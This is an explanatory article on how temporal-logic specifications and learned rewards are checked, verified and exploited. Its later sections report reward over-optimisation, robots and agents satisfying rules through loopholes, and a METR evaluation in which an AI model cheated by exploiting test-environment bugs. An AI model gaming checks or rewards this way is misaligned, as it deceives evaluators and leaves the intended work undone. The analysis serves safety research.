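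Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 thought that "p until q" could hold even if q never happened. Someone who believes this would think a robot could satisfy "no collision until goal" without ever reaching the goal. The same mistake about "since" would not change how they read the drying rule, because that rule uses "since" only after the robot has touched water.

Another formula meant that whenever a red light is on, it goes off at the next step and comes back on at the step after. Several people translated this as "the red light blinks forever", overlooking the possibility that it never comes on. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided this error if they had also had to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

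### How well people spot mismatches

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people could tell if a specification would achieve a stated goal. The specifications were written in signal temporal logic (STL), which applies operators such as "always" and "eventually" to measured quantities over set periods, as in "stay more than one square from the opponent for the next 20 steps".

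The participants were 62 adults from the general public and from formal-methods research groups. Each judged 30 cases, which paired a map of a capture-the-flag game with a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could satisfy it.

Participants averaged 45 per cent correct. Guessing evenly among the three answers would average 33 per cent, but always answering "every plan wins" would average 50 per cent, because that was the right answer for half the specifications. Participants usually got that half right but misjudged most of the specifications that allowed blue to lose. This is less safe than the opposite pattern, because it means approving faulty specifications. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan.

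Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols don't explain the low scores.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would do better if they worked through examples. Each of the 55 participants judged ten specifications in a similar game, with only two possible answers. Two groups had to draw traces before they answered, either three winning traces to support "always wins" or one losing trace to support "can lose". Software told one of these groups whether each trace satisfied the specification.

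The group that drew nothing averaged 62 per cent, the group that drew traces without feedback 66 per cent, and the group that drew them with feedback 67 per cent. These differences were not significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people took. The overall average of 65 per cent can't be compared directly with the earlier study's 45 per cent, because people chose between two answers in this study and three in the earlier one. If people either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it about 30 per cent of the time in this study and 18 per cent in the earlier one.

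The drawings also show how prediction differs from spotting a mismatch. Without feedback, about a third of the traces people drew broke the specification, so many people had trouble with prediction. But when a specification allowed blue to lose, people who answered wrongly were more likely than those who answered correctly to have drawn traces that satisfied it. They had found plans that the specification allowed, but not the ones in which blue would lose. Someone could likewise test the faulty drying rule on many traces in which the robot dries off properly and never see the problem.

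One participant looked for failures by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such failures, and say that lawyers or forensic accountants might be better at it than logicians.

### Training and confidence

Formal training helped a little. In Greenman and colleagues' study, the researchers who took part made fewer errors than the students in both directions. In Siu and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between familiarity with formal methods and accuracy was only 0.28. Hurley and colleagues found no significant relationship, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

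Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. The 13 people in the 2023 study who were most familiar with formal methods were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful. In the 2024 study, people with more experience in science and engineering were more confident, and this relationship was stronger for wrong answers than for right ones. An expert's confident approval of a learned formula is therefore weak evidence that the formula is right.

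Siu and colleagues also describe older research on Z, another formal specification language. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer found that students on a specification course were right 89 per cent of the time about symbols, 79 per cent about logical implications and 63 per cent about incomplete operations. Vinter found that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and that years of experience predicted accuracy best.

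Someone who works with the same robot for years might therefore do better than these participants, who had a single session with an unfamiliar game. The task was also demanding, because participants had to consider everything a specification allowed. But Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and none had tested this on people other than the authors.

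The more recent *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser game meant to make formulas easier for people to learn. In the game, a magician's spells work only when certain formulas are true of the events so far. Like the drying rule, these formulas use backward-looking operators on finite traces.

### What people can find by inspecting a reward

None of these experiments gave a comparison group a reward function to read, so they don't show that formulas are harder to check than rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that people are "notoriously bad" at anticipating when numerical rewards will have unintended consequences, and cite research by Ho, Littman and others on teaching with rewards and punishments.

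Some learned rewards are easy to read. The one that led the recharge robot into lava was built from three named features, and anyone could check that its weight on lava was negative. That check would catch a gross error, such as a reward for touching lava. But a reader also has to predict how an agent will act given the weights. A lava penalty that is large enough on one map can be too small on another, so the reader has to calculate the discounted totals for each map.

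Potential shaping can also make a harmless reward look wrong. Readers can misjudge formulas in the same way, because two formulas that look different may allow the same traces.

A neural reward model, such as those used to train language models, has no short rule to read, but people can change one thing about a response and see how the score changes. For example, if adding empty sentences raises the score, the model is rewarding length. People can also look for the words or internal features that most affect a score, which may suggest what to test next. These methods can reveal faults, but they don't rule out others because, as with formulas, someone has to think of the case that matters.

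### Judging examples and asking exact questions

People may not need to read the objective. Roy and Huang argue that someone who can't write temporal logic may still be able to judge whether a particular trace is acceptable. In their example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up another. A learner's candidate formula, "every pickup is eventually followed by a delivery", sounds right but allows the robot to pick up two objects in a row. A user might not notice this in the formula but can easily reject the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver".

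This is plausible, because people can compare the trace directly with what they want. But the teacher in the experiments was a program, so the results don't show how reliably people would judge traces. Long traces may also be hard to judge, especially if the problem is one brief event.

Software can also answer some questions about a formula exactly. Given the drying rule and the faulty one, it can find a shortest trace that one accepts and the other rejects, "drying tile, water, charger". But the person checking a learned rule usually has no correct formula to compare it with. They can ask a narrower question, such as whether the rule ever lets a wet robot use a charger, but only if they think of it. If they have to write the question in logic, they must translate in the direction in which Greenman and colleagues' participants made the most errors.

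A language model could write the formula instead, but then someone has to check the translation. To help with this, *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) asks models for a short explanation that links each part of the requirement to part of the formula. It also discusses a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Another tool, STL Debugger, shows what a formula means and generates examples. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used STL Debugger to correct its own draft formulas for driving scenarios, and reports that the tool was useful even to researchers with backgrounds in logic.

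Learned rewards permit some of these checks too:

| Check | Formula or automaton | Reward with a few named features | Neural reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the objective itself | Yes, but people often miss faults | Yes, but its effects depend on the map | No |
| Compare its verdicts on examples with a person's | Yes | Yes, by comparing scores | Yes, by comparing scores |
| Get exact answers about all possible traces | Yes, if it is small enough | Often, on a small map with known dynamics | Rarely, for a large model |

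Developers can also use examples to check a reward model, by showing people two responses and seeing whether the model scores the one they prefer higher, so judging examples is not an advantage of logic. Formulas have an advantage with exact questions, at least over neural reward models. Software can compute a neural model's score for any one response, but a search that fails to find a bad response with a high score usually doesn't prove that none exists.

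### How readability changes with size

Size had no significant effect on accuracy in the experiments, where specifications ranged from 17 to 49 symbols in the 2023 study and from 43 to 97 in the 2024 study. The formula for the whole recharge task has about 17 symbols, not counting brackets. Size may still matter, because accuracy was already low for short specifications, and Siu and colleagues saw a slight trend towards more errors on longer ones. They also point out that all but the simplest mobile robots would need more complicated rules than those tested.

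A long specification is easiest to read when it is a list of separate rules joined by "and", because the reader can take them one at a time. But if a reader misreads 15 per cent of rules, as the researchers tested in Greenman and colleagues' study did, and the errors are independent, the chance of reading ten rules correctly is only about 20 per cent. Reading every rule correctly also doesn't reveal whether one is missing.

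Automata can grow much faster than formulas. A formula that requires a robot to visit ten places in any order needs 29 symbols: the ten place names, a "once" for each, and nine "ands". The smallest automaton for the same task needs 1,024 states, because it has to track which places the robot has visited. For other tasks, the automaton is simpler. An automaton with two states can express "visit the charger an even number of times", but no LTL formula can if the formula can mention only the charger.

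## What checking satisfaction does and does not guarantee

People often misread formulas, but software can apply one to a trace without making a mistake. When someone calls a robot "verified" on that basis, they could mean any of three things:

1. This trace satisfies the formula.
2. Every trace the robot can produce satisfies the formula.
3. The formula matches what people intended.

Monitoring can establish the first claim, and model checking or synthesis can establish the second. No formal method can establish the third.

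### Checking a single trace

A monitor feeds each step of a trace to an automaton and looks up the next state. The table does this with the recharge robot's five-state automaton from earlier, on a trace where the robot crosses water and a plain tile, then goes to a charger without drying off. The last column shows what happens if the sensor mistakes the water for a plain tile.

| Actual tile | State with correct labels | State if the sensor misses the water |
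|---|---|---|
| (start) | Dry, not recharged | Dry, not recharged |
| Water | Wet, not recharged | Dry, not recharged |
| Plain | Wet, not recharged | Dry, not recharged |
| Charger | Failed | Dry, recharged (accepting) |

The monitor needs only one look-up per step, so it can run while the robot is working. But one wrong label can make it report a violation as a success, even if the formula is perfect. Wrong labels can also cause errors in learning.

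Suppose the sensor labels each step correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent. The chance that all the labels in a 100-step trace are correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Raising that chance to 99 per cent would require an error rate of about one step in 10,000.

Not every error changes the verdict. Mistaking a plain tile for a drying tile makes no difference if the robot is already dry, but a single false report of lava puts the monitor in "Failed" for the rest of the trace. Adalat and Belardinelli make violations permanent on purpose, so that an agent can't later make up for an unsafe act such as running a red light. With their monitors, a false alarm would also penalise the agent until the trace ends.

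Labelling errors are rarely independent. A camera that can't detect water in bright sunlight will probably miss every puddle on a sunny day. If 99 per cent of steps are labelled correctly on average, the chance of labelling a whole 100-step trace correctly could be anywhere from zero, if every trace contains exactly one error, to 99 per cent, if all the errors fall in one trace out of a hundred.

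### When no finite trace is long enough

Some properties of endless traces can't be settled by watching for any fixed time, even with perfect labels.

| Property | Can a monitor confirm that it holds? | Can a monitor confirm that it fails? |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never touches lava | No | Yes |
| The robot eventually recharges | Yes | No |
| Every request is eventually answered | No | No |

Computer scientists call the first a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, and the other two liveness properties, meaning that something good eventually happens. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) points out that nobody can detect a liveness violation at any particular moment, because the good thing may still happen later.

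A deadline solves this, because if the system must answer every request within ten steps, a monitor can report a failure as soon as ten steps pass without an answer. Fixing the length of the trace also guarantees a verdict, although a request made just before the end may count as unanswered only because the trace stopped.

### Checking every trace

A model checker doesn't have to try every possible trace one by one. It pairs each possible position of the robot with each state of the automaton. An 8-by-8 map has 64 tiles, so with five automaton states there are only 320 pairs. If the robot's policy depends only on the current pair, the check for broken rules works as follows:

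1. Start with the pair that describes the beginning of the task.
2. Add every pair that could come next, given the robot's policy and everything the environment might do.
3. Repeat until no new pairs appear.

If none of these pairs contains "Failed", the robot never breaks a rule on any trace, however long. If one does, the path to it is a counterexample that people can examine.

Model checkers can also settle liveness properties. There are finitely many pairs, so an endless trace must eventually repeat some of them. The checker looks for a loop that the robot could repeat forever without recharging, or with a request still unanswered. If the robot slips at random, the checker can calculate the probability of success instead.

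Synthesis uses similar reasoning to construct a policy. The software treats the environment as an opponent and works backwards from success. It marks a position as winning if the robot can move to a winning position, or if it is the environment's turn and every move leads to one. If the starting position is winning, the robot has a strategy that succeeds whatever the environment does. Otherwise the software reports that the specification is unrealisable.

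Both methods cover only what the model contains. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy that provably satisfies a specification over n steps in the model should satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a correct proof, this lower bound is only about 37 per cent for a task of a thousand steps when ε is one in a thousand.

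Many of the model's assumptions go unstated because they seem obvious. *INPROVF* (2025), which uses language models to repair robot controllers, gives the example that one object cannot be in two places at once. Two cameras that disagree about where a cup is could violate this assumption.

Once an assumption behind a specification is violated, the specification may no longer require anything of the system. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that must work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If too many arrive, a synthesised controller may stop serving any of them. Ignoring the extra planes or responding a little more slowly would be much better. Some synthesis methods therefore keep the damage in proportion to the violation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that self-driving cars monitor whether the model's assumptions hold and switch to a backup system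 when they don't.

### Why no proof covers the intention

A proof relates mathematical objects, such as a model of a robot and a formula. It cannot show that the formula matches what people want, because what people want is not a mathematical object. If someone writes down what they want as a second formula, software can check whether the two formulas are equivalent, but the second formula may be wrong. People can gather evidence about the match by judging traces, as they would in Roy and Huang's method, but the result still depends on their judgements and on which formulas the learner considers.

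Reward functions have the same gap, and they usually also lack a passing score. On a small map with known dynamics, software can calculate that a policy's average reward is 7.3, or that no other policy has a higher one, but someone still has to decide whether 7.3 is safe enough. The exception is a reward machine that gives a reward only at the end of a successful trace, which software can check in the same way as a specification.

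The advantage of checking therefore comes from having a clear standard of success. For a related reason, Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounded reward functions as safety specifications but exclude unbounded ones. They hold that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimising.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

The formula for "every request is eventually answered" is

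□( if request then ◇ answer )

If a rule requires a help-desk robot to answer every request, the robot can satisfy it by answering requests, but also by unplugging the button that people use to make them. With no requests, the rule never applies, so the robot satisfies it vacuously, and model checking would correctly confirm that it does.

Software can detect vacuous success by replacing "◇ answer" with something impossible and checking again. The new formula means "there is never a request", so a robot that satisfies it passed the original check without having to answer anything.

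But vacuous satisfaction can be harmless, as when a recharge robot satisfies the drying rule because it never touches water. Software can detect that a rule never applied, but people have to decide whether that is a problem.

If the specification required at least one request, the robot could satisfy it by pressing the button itself. A better repair would forbid the robot from touching the button, or define "request" as a person needing help, if a sensor could detect that. Rewards have similar problems. A penalty for each unanswered request also gives the robot a reason to unplug the button, and a reward for each answer gives it a reason to create requests, much as language models sometimes game automated tests.

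### Making an assumption false

Controller synthesis has a related loophole. Designers usually can't demand success in every possible environment, so they require the system to do its job only if the environment meets certain assumptions. The system can therefore satisfy the specification by making an assumption false. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match as long as none of the players gets injured, and then injures one.

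In one example, a system must grant each request at the next step. The designers assume that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. The system never grants anything. After the first request, the user must either ask again before receiving a grant or stop asking, and either choice breaks an assumption.

Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, found the same behaviour when they used a standard synthesis tool. Two robots share a small maze with a narrow middle passage. The first must keep visiting two opposite corners, and the designers assume that the second keeps visiting the other two. The tool produced a strategy in which the first robot stays forever in the passage or on one of the second robot's corners. The second robot then can't keep visiting both of its corners, so the assumption fails and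 the specification no longer requires the first robot to visit its own.

There are several partial repairs:

- **Enforce the guarantees until the environment breaks a rule.** Synthesis for GR(1), a widely used fragment of LTL, requires the system to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This prevents the refusal to grant requests at the next step. But if the system only has to grant them eventually, it never breaks its promise at a definite moment, and the loophole returns.
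- **Use only assumptions that the environment can meet by itself.** The system then can't make them false. Bloem and colleagues consider this a rather strong condition, and it fails in the maze, where one robot can always block the other. Brenguier (2016), in *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, gives a method for finding the weakest assumptions of this kind.
- **Remove assumptions that aren't needed.** *Which of My Assumptions are Unnecessary for Realizability* presents a way to find them. This leaves the system with fewer assumptions to break, but some are usually necessary.
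- **Always leave the environment able to meet its assumptions.** Majumdar and colleagues require this at every point in the interaction. In the maze, their algorithm produces a robot that waits for the other to pass, and both robots keep reaching their corners.

The last repair, like the instruction to always be able to return to the start, can't be written as a formula about traces. It also protects only the liveness assumptions that the designers wrote down. If they never mentioned a cleaner who also uses the passage, the robot may still block the cleaner.

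### From demonstrations to a working controller

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) combines learning and synthesis. The learner arranges the demonstrations in a tree and merges similar states until it has a small automaton whose probabilities record how often demonstrators chose each route. It merges two states only if both have the same status under a safety formula supplied by the designers, which prevents a merge from creating an unsafe trace.

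The software then models the robot and its environment as opponents in a game. It computes strategies that complete the learned task whatever the environment does. These strategies differ in how they balance the robot's costs against the demonstrators' preferences. In one test, an underwater robot had to visit a shipwreck and a moving school of fish. It completed the task in all 1,000 simulations with randomly chosen environment strategies.

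| Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| The learned automaton accepts no trace that breaks the safety formula | The designers' formula, and demonstrations that all obey it |
| The robot completes the learned task | A model that includes every move the environment can make, and correct labels |
| The cost never exceeds a stated limit | The same model, with the right cost for each action |

None of these guarantees ensures that the learned task is the one the demonstrator intended. Watanabe and colleagues gave their learner the five recharge demonstrations from Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' experiment. It learned that the robot must dry off before recharging, but also that it must reach the charger in the next step after leaving the drying tile, because every demonstration that used a drying tile happened to do this. A wet robot could not complete this learned task on a map where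 the charger is too far from the drying tile. Watanabe and colleagues note that more demonstrations could correct the rule if the demonstrator didn't intend it.

The strongest safety guarantee applies to the part that people wrote by hand. When the learner merged states aggressively and had no safety formula, it produced an automaton that required only reaching a charger, not avoiding lava. Adding the safety formula fixed this, but a handwritten formula can also be wrong. In an experiment with a cocktail-making robot, the stated rule was that the third liquor must never come before the other two. The printed formula forbids the other two only at the step immediately after the third. If the trace includes steps where nothing happens, the robot could use the third liquor, pause, and then use the first without violating the formula. The robot used the right order in the experiment, but a proof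 that it obeyed the formula would not have guaranteed that order.

### The dispute over "guaranteed safe" AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of guarantee to powerful AI systems. Their proposal combines a world model, which predicts how the system's outputs affect the world, with a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system satisfies the specification in the model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. They argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance. For example, users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though it had been evaluated for months.

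They consider learned reward functions an unreliable source of specifications for now, because the data usually fit more than one reward and the resulting models are hard to interpret. They cite Vazquez-Chanlatte's work among the alternatives. A learned formula would be easier for the verifier to use, but demonstrations often fit more than one formula too.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used a formal tool to check software on the craft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof didn't cover the landing itself or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

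Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful would require a world model that predicts how any new virus affects a human body. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

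Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They say a world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee. Where people are hard to predict, the model can allow a range of behaviour and the verifier can check all of it. This keeps any proof valid but can make one impossible to find. If the model allows people to react to a chatbot's advice in any way, no advice is provably harmless.

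They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, accurate world models must be possible. But a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one successful plan, whereas the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might choose. People also may not have such a model, or be able to understand it, before the AI is available.

Defenders have since replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify arbitrary ones, and that AI will make proofs much easier to produce. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes extracting the algorithm a neural network had learned for adding numbers, turning it into ordinary code and proving that it works for all numbers. The speaker calls this a toy example. Easier proofs would help with the verifier, but Dickson's main objections concern the world model and the specification.

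Dickson disagrees with Dalrymple and colleagues less than it appears, because some of the most ambitious claims he criticizes come from a separate paper by Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probabilistic limits, and some of their near-term examples are modest, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

Another of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the specification is easy to write, and most of the proof concerns how the machine compares each order with the list. A dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass the check, and the proof would still be correct.

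## What happens when a wrong objective is optimised

An agent that optimises an objective searches for the behaviour that scores highest under it, and that behaviour may score highly only because the objective is wrong. Similarly, if a list used to screen DNA orders is missing one dangerous sequence, a random order will almost never contain that sequence, but someone looking for a gap may find it. Researchers often measure the result of optimising a wrong objective as regret, which is how much worse a policy does on the true objective than the best available policy.

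### Small average errors and high regret

Developers usually test a learned reward on behaviour similar to its training data, where mistakes about rare behaviour hardly affect the average error. Suppose the reward scores 999 of 1,000 traces correctly and overrates the other by 10 points. If all the traces are equally common in the data, the average error is only 0.01. But if the overrated trace scores highest, an agent that can choose any of the traces to maximise the reward will produce that one every time, and the average error will be 10.

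*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a language model has three possible responses to a prompt. Two have probabilities of 49 per cent each and true acceptability scores of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 per cent and a score of 0.4. The learned reward gives 60 per cent of its weight to true acceptability and 40 per cent to an irrelevant feature.

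Suppose the irrelevant feature is 1 for the rare response and 0 for the others. The learned rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Over the model's ordinary responses, the learned reward correlates with true acceptability at 0.82, so it looks trustworthy. The table shows what happens when training multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), where r is its learned reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

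| Optimisation | Chance of the rare response | Average learned reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| λ = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| λ = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| λ = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 100% | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Mild optimisation helps because it mostly moves probability from the 0.6 response to the 0.9 one. Stronger optimisation moves probability to the rare response. At maximum optimisation, the regret is 0.5, and the model does much worse than it did before training.

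In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) optimised flawed rewards without restriction in five simulated environments, and in all five the result was worse by the true objective than the policy they started from. In a traffic simulator, the agent controlled a few cars and earned reward for high average speed, which goes with short journeys when people drive normally. It learned to block the on-ramps, so that highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Its true score, based on total commuting time, was about 25 times as bad as that of an ordinary driving policy. However, only one of the five rewards was learned, and people wrote the other four.

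A learned reward function can predict a demonstrator's actions accurately and still lead to high regret when optimised. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. It may even predict better than a learner that infers the right goal but makes a few small mistakes about the plan. An agent that optimised the wrong reward would continue the boring task on day 100.

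### How far a learned reward can be pushed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall in language models. Human labels are expensive, so a large reward model stood in for people and labelled pairs of responses. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and the researchers optimised against the smaller models. One method was best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the true reward under best-of-n follows

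R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the second d. Larger reward models and more data gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the one before.

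Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much more optimisation extra data can support. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the original policy. Developers should therefore raise K only in step with log M. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by about 40 per cent.

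Their experiments covered that range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, and the formula fitted well. For the smallest reward model, however, growth with log M itself fitted about equally well, which would make extra data more valuable. In either case, more data delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it.

### Loopholes in specifications

A loophole is a trace that the learned rule accepts and the true rule rejects. For example, the faulty drying rule discussed earlier accepts the trace "drying tile, water, charger". A trace that satisfies the rule vacuously is also a loophole if people wanted the robot to do what the rule describes. Demonstrations leave loopholes open because they seldom show whether an unusual trace is acceptable.

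Suppose the learned rule accepts 1,000 routes on a map, of which 999 are fine and one is a loophole. A robot that picks an accepted route at random will use the loophole 0.1 per cent of the time. The rule gives the robot no reason to prefer the loophole, since all 1,000 routes score 1. But designers usually also want robots to save time and battery power. If the loophole is one step shorter than every other route, a robot that takes the shortest accepted route will use it every time.

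A weaker preference for short routes can also matter. Suppose the other 999 routes are equally long, and the robot is 100 times as likely to pick the loophole as any one of them. It then uses the loophole about 9 per cent of the time. If it is 1,000 times as likely, it uses the loophole about half the time.

When outcomes are uncertain, a robot may choose a loophole even if its objective doesn't penalise effort. Suppose the correct route runs beside lava and satisfies both the learned rule and the true one 95 per cent of the time. A safer route uses the loophole and satisfies the learned rule 99 per cent of the time, but never the true one. A robot that maximises its chance of satisfying the learned rule takes the loophole, and its regret under the true rule is 0.95.

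In general, for an agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the learned rule,

regret ≤ L + N

where L is the probability that the agent's own policy produces a loophole trace. N is the probability that the best policy produces an acceptable trace that the learned rule rejects. Neither is an error rate on training data. A rule that misclassifies one trace in 1,000 can therefore have a regret close to 1, just as a reward with a low average error can have a high regret.

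The logical form prevents one kind of error, because no trace can score more than 1. Suppose a loophole works 10 per cent of the time, the correct route works 90 per cent of the time, and failure scores 0. Even if the learned rule wrongly accepts the loophole, the expected scores are at most 0.1 for the loophole and 0.9 for the correct route, so the robot takes the correct route. If a learned reward mistakenly gave 20 points for the loophole and 1 for the correct route, the expected rewards would be 2 and 0.9, so the robot would try the loophole. A reward limited to values between 0 and 1 would also prevent this.

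Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which random behaviour is safe but a highly capable agent with a wrong objective causes a catastrophe. This can happen even in their simplest model, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, so a yes-or-no standard does not remove the danger. They prove that a safe objective must contain a lot of information about what people want, because many of the outcomes it identifies as safe may turn out to be unreachable.

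However, this version of the proof assumes that knowing whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about the others, whereas a short rule like "never touch lava" classifies a vast number of traces at once. Marklund and colleagues also consider groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that the information needed may still be enormous. The result is therefore less worrying for a robot on a small map than for an agent that can affect the world in many ways. They also show that limited optimisation of a suitable objective can do better than random behaviour.

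### Erring towards strictness

Specifications have a natural order, because some rules imply others. If the learned rule implies the true one, every trace it accepts also satisfies the true rule, so it has no loopholes. A learner that can't choose between candidates can therefore require the agent to satisfy all of them. The combined rule implies each candidate, so if there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rule is among them, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the combined rule has no loopholes.

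In the water example, a robot that must satisfy both "never get wet" and "dry before recharging" stays dry. It may have to take a long detour or go without charging, but it won't reach the charger wet.

Reward learning can also be made cautious, commonly by training several reward models and either penalising behaviour that they score differently or using the lowest score. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes such ensembles as a practical way to reduce over-optimisation. If every score is 1 or 0, taking the lowest is the same as joining rules with "and".

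With other rewards, an option's lowest score across models depends on how each model's scores are scaled, which the data often don't determine. Suppose one model gives options X and Y scores of 3 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2. Each option's lowest score is 1, so they tie. If we double the second model's scores, X wins by 2 to 1, and if we halve them, Y wins by 1 to 0.5. Designers therefore have to put the scores on a common scale before they can say which estimate is cautious.

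An ensemble of learned reward functions can't correct a mistake that all its members share. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, conclude that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Likewise, joining several learned rules doesn't close a loophole that they all contain.

Another cautious method keeps the agent close to ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

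true gain ≥ (1/c) × [learned gain − √((1 − c²) × χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations of the original policy's rewards, and c is the correlation between learned and true reward under that policy. The χ² term measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the original, and it grows quickly when rare behaviour becomes common. In the three-response example, this guarantees a true score of at least 0.80 when λ is 0.1, but only 0.36 at maximum optimisation.

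With a χ² penalty of this kind, agents beat the original policy in all five of Laidlaw and colleagues' environments. The reported results use the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each environment, but designers wouldn't normally have the true reward. A specification learner could use a similar restriction. In the example with 1,000 routes, suppose the robot may make no route more than ten times as likely as it would be under random choice. It would then use the loophole at most 1 per cent of the time.

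Strictness works best for prohibitions, where doing nothing is usually acceptable. When a rule requires action, a stricter version can lead to worse behaviour. Suppose the true rule is "reach the charger within 15 steps without touching lava", but a cautious learner requires it within 10. The robot has two options:

| Route | Steps | Chance of avoiding lava | Chance of satisfying the strict rule | Chance of satisfying the true rule |
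|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way round | 12 | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Dash past the lava | 8 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A robot that maximises its chance of satisfying the strict rule takes the dash and touches lava 40 per cent of the time, even though the rule has no loopholes. The guarantee covers only traces that satisfy the rule, so it does not limit how the agent fails.

Making one part of a rule stricter can also make the whole rule less strict. Under the rule "If a person is nearby, stop", a robot will stop less often if it needs more evidence before it counts something as a person. To err towards strictness, designers would have to make the condition easier to meet.

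### Pass-or-fail checks in practice

Many recent failures involve automated checks that people wrote by hand. These failures are evidence about yes-or-no objectives, but not about how well a system can learn such objectives.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 public programming tasks with hidden tests. Human reviewers judged 249 of the tasks broken, an automated process flagged 200, and OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent are broken. Some tests are too strict and reject correct programs over details missing from the instructions. Others check too little, so incomplete work passes. The two methods differed on how often this second fault was the main problem, with human reviewers choosing it in 9.4 per cent of all tasks and the automated process in 4.1 per cent.

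An agent's score can depend heavily on how evaluators treat its use of loopholes. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

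| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's abilities, and notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. The results show that a capable agent can find many ways to pass a check without doing the intended work, but not how it would behave under a learned rule.

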